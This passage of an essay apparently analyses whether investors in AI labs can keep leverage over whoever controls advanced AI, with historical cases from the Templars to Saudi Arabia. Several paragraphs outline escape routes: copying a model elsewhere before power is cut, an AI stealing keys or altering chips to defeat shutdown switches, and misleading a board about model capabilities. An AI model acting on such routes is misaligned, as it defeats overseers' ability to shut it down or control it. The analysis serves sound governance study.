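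SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it cut off Anthropic's access to its chips. A single customer supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, and an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. In late November the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 older chips. It also reported that SpaceX had cut rents on newer chips by 20 to 35 percent for smaller customers, according to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. None of the companies had confirmed this. If it is right, losing those machines would hurt Anthropic less than it would have in May, because Anthropic could rent others more cheaply.

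Chips also make poor security for a loan. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) finds that a borrower can build a reputation for honesty more easily when it can also offer an asset as security. But in the paper's model, a borrower who cares only about money always defaults if the asset's price has fallen very low. Because chips lose value quickly, a patron whose claim rests on them may soon have little security, whereas a power station keeps its value longer.

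A controller with enough warning could copy its model to another site before the owner turned off the power. It could also build spare capacity, so that losing one supplier would do it little harm. If it controlled the local police or had machines that could do their job, it could take over the building and keep the power on.

### Putting data centres in other countries

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies that develop AGI. To make the companies harder to seize, he suggests spreading their data centres over several countries. If the American government took over such a company, the host countries could seize the sites on their territory. Whoever took over a company with 40 percent of its computing power abroad would have to expect to lose that 40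 percent.

A host government may protect its own fund better than anyone else's. If a Gulf state hosts the data centre, a Canadian pension fund that helped pay for it trades the risk of an American seizure for the risk of a Gulf one. The controller can also keep its newest chips and best models at home, so the foreign sites matter less each year.

Treaties are another way to get help from abroad. *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain* argues that investment agreements now protect investors from the renegotiations that Vernon described, so governments have to get their contracts right at the start. But arbitrators can't enforce their own awards. If a government refuses to pay, the investor has to find some of that government's property in a country whose courts will seize it. A controller that kept all its assets at home and needed little foreign trade could ignore the award.

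Having allies can matter as much as having a treaty. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had cultivated allies in Chile and abroad, got nearly full compensation. Anaconda, another American company, had no allies in Chile and got nothing. Bostrom hopes to create similar allies by letting political and business elites buy shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose confiscation. A controller could still pay the influential shareholders and cheat the others.

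State patrons can also threaten sabotage, which a private fund can't. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state could sabotage a rival's AI project, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres, if the project seemed likely to give the rival dominance. They are writing about national survival, and a state would probably not risk war over unpaid dividends. A controller would still have to be more careful with a sovereign wealth fund than with a pension fund, at least until it could defend its data centres.

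### Backing every lab

MGX has stakes in three leading labs, which makes it more likely to own part of the winner if one lab pulls far ahead. Bostrom suggests that investors worried about a monopoly could buy shares in every plausible contender. This protects them against choosing the wrong lab, but not against a winner that refuses to pay its shareholders.

Investors can use stakes in rival labs as leverage only while those labs remain close to the leader. A fund cheated by the leading lab could then put its next billion into a competitor, which might harm the lab that cheated it. Whoever controls the leading lab could remove this threat by buying its rivals or persuading the government to shut them down. In one version of Bostrom's proposal, the government deliberately helps a single company by obstructing its competitors and letting it buy them.

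### Using votes before they stop working

Most patrons get few control rights from today's labs. A patron with a veto or a board seat would have to use it while people at the lab still obeyed the board. It could insist that several people hold the passwords to the most capable system, and that outside engineers check whose instructions the system follows. It could also require the board's approval before anyone moved a model to another company. These measures might make it harder for executives to take control later.

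A lab that wanted to avoid this could mislead the patron's director about what its models could do, build a second system outside the agreed controls, or issue new shares until the patron's vote no longer counted. While the lab still has other offers, it can refuse such terms.

A patron that expects power to shift could be making a mistake if it trades its control rights for a larger share of the profits. After the shift, it would receive that share only if the controller were willing to pay. A seat on the board might have let the patron prevent the shift.

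### A switch in the owner's hands

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways to share the income from AI with ordinary citizens. A basic income gives citizens money but hardly any control over the machines that produce it. If they own shares instead, they can vote. Citizens would have the most control, including physical control, if each owned particular pieces of equipment fitted with a device that let the owner direct the equipment, shut it down or even destroy it.

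Trammell and Ho compare the switch to a strike. Workers have had political power partly because they can stop working, and switches would let owners stop the machines. They admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that putting destruction devices in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks. They also doubt that switches are strictly necessary, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people who can't make such a threat.

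Their proposal is for citizens, but a patron could ask for the same thing. Suppose MGX paid for a tenth of a lab's chips and could turn them off from Abu Dhabi. The switch would be more useful than a lawsuit if the lab no longer feared the courts. It would also be a more believable threat than a bomb, because MGX could turn the chips back on after the lab paid. But losing a tenth of its chips might not hurt the lab much, and if MGX could turn off all of them, the lab would have to worry about MGX demanding more than it was owed. In the earlier example, a patron whose switch could do 40 units of damage could demand 40 instead of the 30 it was owed.

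Bostrom describes a version that spreads the power to shut down data centres among several countries. Each country has a secret digital key and uses it to sign messages to the data centres, which keep running only if they receive enough of them. This is safer for the patrons than a switch that sends a command to stop, because a controller could block that command by cutting the cables, whereas cutting them here would shut down its own machines.

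The number of messages the data centres require affects both how easily the controller can cheat and how easily a few countries can shut the machines down. Suppose any six of nine countries can stop the machines by staying silent. The data centres then need at least four messages to run. If four are enough, a controller that wanted to cheat most of the nine could pay just four of them to keep sending. Since any four would do, the countries might undercut each other until their messages cost the controller very little, as competing financiers did in the earlier example. If the data centres needed all nine messages, each country would have a veto, so one hostile government could shut everything down.

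The controller could also attack the switches directly. It might steal the keys, threaten the people who hold them or alter the chips so they no longer check for messages. An AI capable enough to free the controller from its patrons might also be very good at finding flaws in the switches. Designers could make tampering slow and expensive, but they would have to do so before knowing how capable that AI would be.

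The controller might find it easier to leave the switches alone and build new machines without them. If the number of machines doubled every year and none of the new ones had a switch, after five years the patrons could turn off only about 3 percent of the total. The patrons would also need some say over the factories.

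## Rulers who kept or discarded their financiers

Kings and presidents have often borrowed from people they could have arrested. Some of those lenders grew rich and others went to prison. Their fate depended largely on whether the ruler still needed money, whether someone else could supply it, and who commanded the armed men.

| Ruler and financiers | Did the ruler need money? | Could someone else supply it? | Who commanded the armed men? | What happened |
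|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philip IV of France and the Templars, 1307 | Yes, badly | Yes, Italian bankers and taxpayers | The king, inside France | He arrested them and took their property |
| Mohammed bin Salman and the Saudi rich, 2017 | Yes | Yes, oil buyers and foreign investors | The crown prince | They handed over assets to get out |
| Philip II of Spain and the Genoese, 1575 | Yes, almost every year | Not on the scale he needed | The king | He stopped paying, then settled |
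| Mexican governments and manufacturers, 1910–1929 | Yes | Not quickly | Several rival armies | Most owners kept their factories |

Needing money gave Philip IV and Mohammed bin Salman a reason to rob the rich rather than treat them well, because they could use the seized wealth without its owners' help.

### The Templars

The Templars were an order of Christian knights founded around 1119 to protect pilgrims in the Holy Land. Their houses across Europe stored valuables and moved money for crusaders, and over time the order became a bank. Its Paris house held the French royal treasury for much of the thirteenth century.

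Philip IV fought expensive wars in Gascony and Flanders. He taxed the clergy, put less silver in his coins, and in 1306 expelled the Jews from France and took their property. In September 1307 he sent sealed orders to his officials, and on 13 October they arrested Templars across the country on charges of heresy. Many confessed under torture, and the pope dissolved the order in 1312.

The order was an army as well as a bank, but most of its fighting men were in Cyprus. Its members in France were largely older men, clerks and farm managers, and few resisted. Philip could also do without the order's services, since Italian bankers would lend to him and his own officials could run a treasury.

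Philip probably gained less than he had hoped. The pope gave the Templars' lands to a rival order, the Hospitallers. Philip then claimed that the Templars had never returned money he had deposited with them, and in 1313 the Hospitallers agreed to pay him 200,000 livres. The Templars who might have disputed that figure were dead or in prison. Nobody knows how much more he made from the rents his officials had collected since 1307, or from debts to the Templars that he no longer had to pay. Historians don't agree that money was his main motive, because he was very devout and may have believed the charges.

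### The Ritz-Carlton

The rich Saudis whom the government detained in 2017 were mostly owners and investors rather than the government's bankers, but they too had relied on the ruling family's favour. On 4 November, the authorities began rounding up princes, officials and businessmen, and held many of them in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh. They included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, one of the world's richest men. The Los Angeles Times' *What's behind Saudi Arabia's anti-corruption crackdown* (2018) reported that many observers thought the crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, was trying to intimidate his rivals and consolidate his power, and perhaps carrying out an enormous shakedown.

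Another detainee, Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, had commanded the National Guard, a force separate from the regular army, until the king dismissed him the same day. After his dismissal, none of the detainees commanded soldiers who might have come to the hotel to free them. Miteb reportedly paid $1 billion for his freedom, according to WGBH's *Saudi Banks and Businesses Feel Effects of High-Profile Detentions* (2017).

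In January 2019 the Saudi Royal Court announced that it had recovered about $106.6 billion in cash, real estate, businesses and securities from settlements with 87 people. Daily Sabah (2019) reported that it had summoned or questioned 381 people. Eight refused to settle and were accused of corruption, and another 56 remained under investigation because the attorney general would not settle with them.

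The government has never shown how it arrived at that total. Radio Farda pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell whether the figure was realistic because the government mostly refused to describe the allegations or the settlements. Sources in Middle East Eye's *After the Saudi purge* said the numbers did not add up. In December 2018 the finance minister said the government had collected a little over 50 billion riyals ($13.3 billion) that year, according to *The $13 Billion Saudi “Purge”* (2018). Both figures could be right if most of the $106.6 billion was in land and company shares, which are hard to value and slow to sell. The $13.3 billion would have covered about a quarter of the budget deficit forecast for 2018, which the full $106.6 billion would have covered twice.

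Fortune (2018) reported that the crown prince still needed foreign investors for his plan to make the economy less dependent on oil, and that the secrecy of the detentions worried them. An economist cited by WGBH said that freezing rich customers' accounts had also left Saudi banks short of cash. Even so, Middle East Eye described Apple and Amazon as rushing to invest in the kingdom soon afterwards. Foreign companies may have decided that this was a quarrel among Saudis and that they wouldn't be targeted next.

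Some of the pressure was apparently aimed at acquiring particular companies. The ABA Journal's *Ritz-Carlton detainees were pressured to give assets to Saudis*, relaying a New York Times investigation, mentions the transfer of the media company MBC, which the crown prince had tried to buy in 2015. A patron that owns something the controller wants, such as a power station, may therefore be in more danger than one that owns only an index fund, once the controller can seize the power station and run it without the patron.

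### Why Philip II settled with the Genoese

Philip II of Spain stopped paying his bankers four times between 1557 and 1596. They had no army or court that could make him pay, but they kept lending. To find out why, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of the crown's loan contracts from 1566 to 1600 in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*. Genoese bankers supplied about two-thirds of the money.

Castile, the kingdom that paid for most of Philip's empire, was at peace for a total of six months in his 42-year reign. The silver fleets from America brought in 40 percent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others. His soldiers expected to be paid every year, so he needed somebody to lend him money until the next fleet came in.

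In theory, as Bulow and Rogoff argue, Philip could have stopped repaying his lenders and saved the money for bad years, but he had nowhere safe to keep it. In 1567 a Genoese banker failed to repay 300,000 ducats that Philip had deposited with him in Milan. A lab today can put its savings in government bonds, so it could stop relying on lenders more easily than Philip.

The largest default that the contracts cover came in September 1575, when Philip suspended payments on 14.6 million ducats of short-term loans, nearly twice his annual revenue. The Genoese stopped lending, and for two years nobody else lent to him either. His officials offered several of the biggest Genoese families better treatment of their old loans in exchange for new ones, but no deal followed.

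The Fugger family of Augsburg had the best chance to profit from being Philip's only lender. He had exempted them from the default because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders, and their agent in Spain suggested a new loan. Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and then treat the family as badly as they had treated the Genoese. The Fuggers could not lend as much as the king needed, so he would eventually have to make peace with the Genoese, and he would then have little reason to repay the Fuggers.

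The Genoese also lent in overlapping groups, married into one another's families and held bonds that secured one another's loans. In 1569, for example, the Centurión and Spinola families lent the king 80,000 ducats, and he arranged for six other Genoese bankers to make half of the repayment. If the Spinola had later made a private deal with him, the six bankers could have kept that money.

This removed the incentive to leave, which a simple pact among funds can't do. In the earlier example, a fund could gain almost 0.5 at once by breaking a ten-member pact. If the other nine held 0.5 of its assets and could keep them, it would gain nothing by leaving, however impatient it was. AI investors could do the same by lending in overlapping groups, although regulators might object if they used the arrangement to agree on prices.

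Philip settled with his bankers in 1577. They recovered an average of 62 percent of what he owed them. The figure was 70 percent for loans backed by the best collateral and 42 percent for loans with none. They also lent him another 5 million ducats. After he defaulted in 1596, they settled in about a year and lost 20 percent.

The loans made between defaults were very profitable, even though those losses look terrible. The estimates below come from *Serial defaults, serial profits* (Drelichman and Voth, 2010), which calculates the payments clause by clause. For comparison, the king's long-term bonds paid about 7 percent a year.

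| | Yearly return if the king had kept every promise | Yearly return after the settlements | Yearly return if he had repaid nothing after the 1575 and 1596 defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short-term lending | 19.7% | 15.5% | 7.0% |
| Spinola family | 20.6% | 19.3% | 16.8% |
| Grimaldo family | 18.6% | 11.7% | 2.6% |
| Maluenda family | 26.1% | 20.6% | 10.9% |
| One Maluenda loan, July 1595 | 12.5% | −5.3% | −61.1% |

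The Maluenda brothers agreed in that last contract to lend about 349,000 ducats in 13 payments. The king repaid the first part on time but defaulted in October 1596, just as the final repayment was due. The brothers lost money on this loan but profited greatly from their lending to the king overall. Only five of the 60 families that risked their own money lost any, and those five lost a combined total of less than 0.1 percent of what the bankers lent.

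The returns are estimates, because the contracts record what the king promised and he often paid late. After deducting the bankers' costs, inflation and the 7 percent that bonds would have earned, Drelichman and Voth calculate a margin of 3 to 5 percent a year. That may be slightly too low, since inflation would also have reduced the value of the bond payments.

The bankers had less success when they tried to hurt the king directly. The Genoese stopped transferring his money to Flanders, where unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp in 1576. Some historians have concluded that this forced him to settle. However, German and Spanish bankers kept moving money for him, and Drelichman and Voth show that he sent far more than the mutineers were owed, but his governor in Flanders had died and he had too few loyal officials there to carry out his orders.

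Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley (2014), in *Extorting tax grants from the Cortes*, argue that Philip II stopped paying his bankers to put pressure on the cities of Castile, whose assembly was refusing to raise taxes. The default froze credit throughout the kingdom, so trade fairs closed and banks failed. The cities agreed to double their tax commitment in November 1577, and three weeks later the king signed a settlement with the bankers on terms that had been ready since the spring.

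If that is right, the bankers' refusal to lend may not be why Philip II settled when he did. Still, he wanted the higher taxes largely so that he could borrow more, which suggests he never meant to do without bankers for long. Drelichman and Voth's *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* reports that he could borrow again within a year or two of each default.

The Genoese also passed some of their losses on to their depositors, whose money had funded much of their lending. During the default, many residents of Castile asked the king for help because they couldn't get their deposits back, but Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley found that he protected the bankers. A controller might similarly protect a large fund whose money it wanted again, and leave the fund's own investors to bear the loss.

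### Owners who survived the Mexican Revolution

Mexico's revolution began in 1910, and armies and factions fought over the government for the next two decades. The size, ownership and productivity growth of Mexican manufacturing nevertheless changed little in that time, except between 1914 and 1917, according to Haber, Razo and Maurer's chapter *Industry* (2003).

Haber, Razo and Maurer trace the owners' survival to an arrangement from the dictatorship of Porfirio Díaz, who fell in 1911. His government couldn't protect everybody's property, so it protected selected owners and shared the profits with powerful politicians. Robbing those owners would have hurt politicians whose support Díaz needed. The arrangement could work without the rule of law or a stable government. "What they require is credible threats of retaliation by investors," Haber, Razo and Maurer write of such mechanisms, as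 quoted in the review essay *It’s Not Personal, It’s Strictly Business* (2005). The threat could come from a foreign power or from a strong political group at home.

The revolution removed Díaz and his friends, but his successors also needed taxes to pay their armies. A factory produced taxes only while it was running, and a general who seized one would have had to find managers, cotton and customers. After 1918 the labour movement took over the politicians' role in the arrangement. Unions wanted the factories open because their members worked there, and presidents wanted the unions' support against rebellious generals.

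Owners whose assets were easier to seize did worse. In 1916 Venustiano Carranza's government in Mexico took the gold and silver in the banks' vaults, which it could spend without the bankers' help. It then had trouble borrowing, and later governments had to offer bankers generous terms to return.

Foreign oil companies had a stronger position. When President Obregón raised their export taxes in 1921, they stopped shipments, and he soon compromised because he badly needed the revenue. President Cárdenas expropriated them in 1938. By then Mexico was producing only about a quarter as much oil as in 1921, and Mexican workers knew how to run the wells.

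A fall in prices could also make owners easier to expropriate. *Elite Competition and State Capacity Development*, which studies Mexico around the Great Depression, finds that expropriation increased after local commodity prices fell. The owners had less money to resist with, and the government presumably lost less tax revenue by driving them out. Owners of AI chips could face the same problem if the price of computing collapsed.

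Not everyone accepts that Mexican business came through the revolution so well. Musacchio and Gomez-Galvarriato say that recent research on the death toll suggests a gloomier picture. The deaths don't contradict the evidence on factories, but they are a reason not to infer from surviving companies that the country was doing well.

### Dictators who gained by robbing the rich

Latin American dictators who made large seizures of land, natural resources or banks between 1950 and 2002 tended to stay in power longer than those who did not, according to *If You're Against Them You're With Us* (Albertus and Menaldo, 2012). If rulers mostly needed their rich supporters, those who robbed them should have been more likely to fall.

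Their explanation starts with the group that put the dictator in power, often army officers or a party. Its members worry that he will drop them and rely on the old elite of landowners and bankers. By seizing that elite's property, he makes it his enemy and shows his backers that he has nobody else to turn to. Mexico's later presidents similarly reassured their party's elite by repressing the opposition, according to the 2026 interview in Fortune.

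The appendix *A Signaling Model of Autocratic Expropriation* gives the formal version. In an example with invented numbers, the officers' support is worth 10 to a dictator. A dictator loyal to the officers would lose 6, through trouble and lost investment, if he seized the elite's property. A disloyal one would lose 15, because he was hoping to replace the officers with that elite. Only the loyal dictator seizes the property, so the officers learn that they can trust him. If the loyal dictator would lose 12, neither would seize it, and the officers would learn nothing.

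AI might greatly lower the cost of such seizures, because machines could run a confiscated mine or bank. If the costs fell to 2 and 5, both kinds of dictator might seize the property, so a seizure would no longer prove loyalty. A controller whose machines had replaced the officers would have nobody to reassure, which removes one reason to seize the property of the rich, but it would also have one less reason to fear doing so.

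In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy* (2015), Albertus applies the argument to Peru's military government and points out that taking property from the elite can both reassure a ruler's supporters and pay for measures that make a revolt by the poor less likely. Peru's officers took power in 1968 and broke up the big estates, which gave land to peasants who might otherwise have rebelled.

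The statistics can't prove that the seizures kept anyone in power. Dictators who already felt safe may have been more willing to seize assets, and those who lasted longer had more time to do so. A weak elite might also explain both the seizure and the dictator's survival. Two of the region's most famous expropriators, Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala and Salvador Allende of Chile, fell to military coups, but both were elected, so a study of autocracies leaves them out.

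Paying for a ruler's rise does not guarantee his gratitude. Several of the Russian oligarchs who helped re-elect Boris Yeltsin in 1996 lost their companies after Vladimir Putin succeeded him, though others kept theirs by staying out of politics. German industrialists mostly did well under Hitler, but the steel magnate Fritz Thyssen, who had given money to the Nazi Party, fled in 1939, and the state confiscated his property.

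### What these cases can tell AI patrons

People remember the Templars because the king burned their leader at the stake, but they are much less likely to remember a lender who was repaid on time. Suppose 100 rulers borrow heavily and 10 of them rob their lenders. If history books cover 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the other 90, a reader will find 8 robberies in 17 cases and conclude that almost half of all rulers rob their lenders.

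Price records are less affected by this. *Sovereign Bonds since Waterloo* (Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, 2019) uses 266,000 monthly prices for foreign-currency bonds that up to 91 governments issued between 1815 and 2016. Investors earned more than 6 percent a year after inflation, including the losses from wars and defaults. That was 3 to 4 percentage points more than American or British government bonds paid. These figures leave out governments that nobody would lend to and rulers who robbed rich people at home. Still, they are strong evidence that lending to someone no court can control doesn't usually end badly.

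A more serious difficulty is that all these rulers depended on large numbers of people. Philip IV could do without the Templars, but not without the officials who arrested them or the subjects who paid his taxes. When nobles in several provinces formed leagues against a new war tax in 1314, he had to drop it. The cases therefore show what can happen when a ruler no longer needs one group of financiers, but not what would happen if he needed almost no one.

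Even the financiers who did well relied on people whom AI might replace. Philip II borrowed mainly to pay soldiers, who mutinied in Flanders 32 times during his reign. A ruler with robot soldiers would not need to borrow for wages, though he might have to borrow heavily to buy the robots. Unions helped protect Mexico's manufacturers, but a fully automated factory would have no union to defend its owner.

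The Saudi case may be the closest to the future that AI's financiers worry about, because much of the government's income came from oil rather than from its subjects' work. The crown prince still needed guards, bankers and foreign companies, and most of the people he detained were eventually released. Someone who controlled obedient machines would need fewer such people.

Someone who controls advanced AI might also have less reason to seize property. Philip IV and the Mexican generals did so partly because they were short of money. A controller whose machines could make almost anything might leave a financier's fortune alone, since taking it would add very little to what the machines produced.
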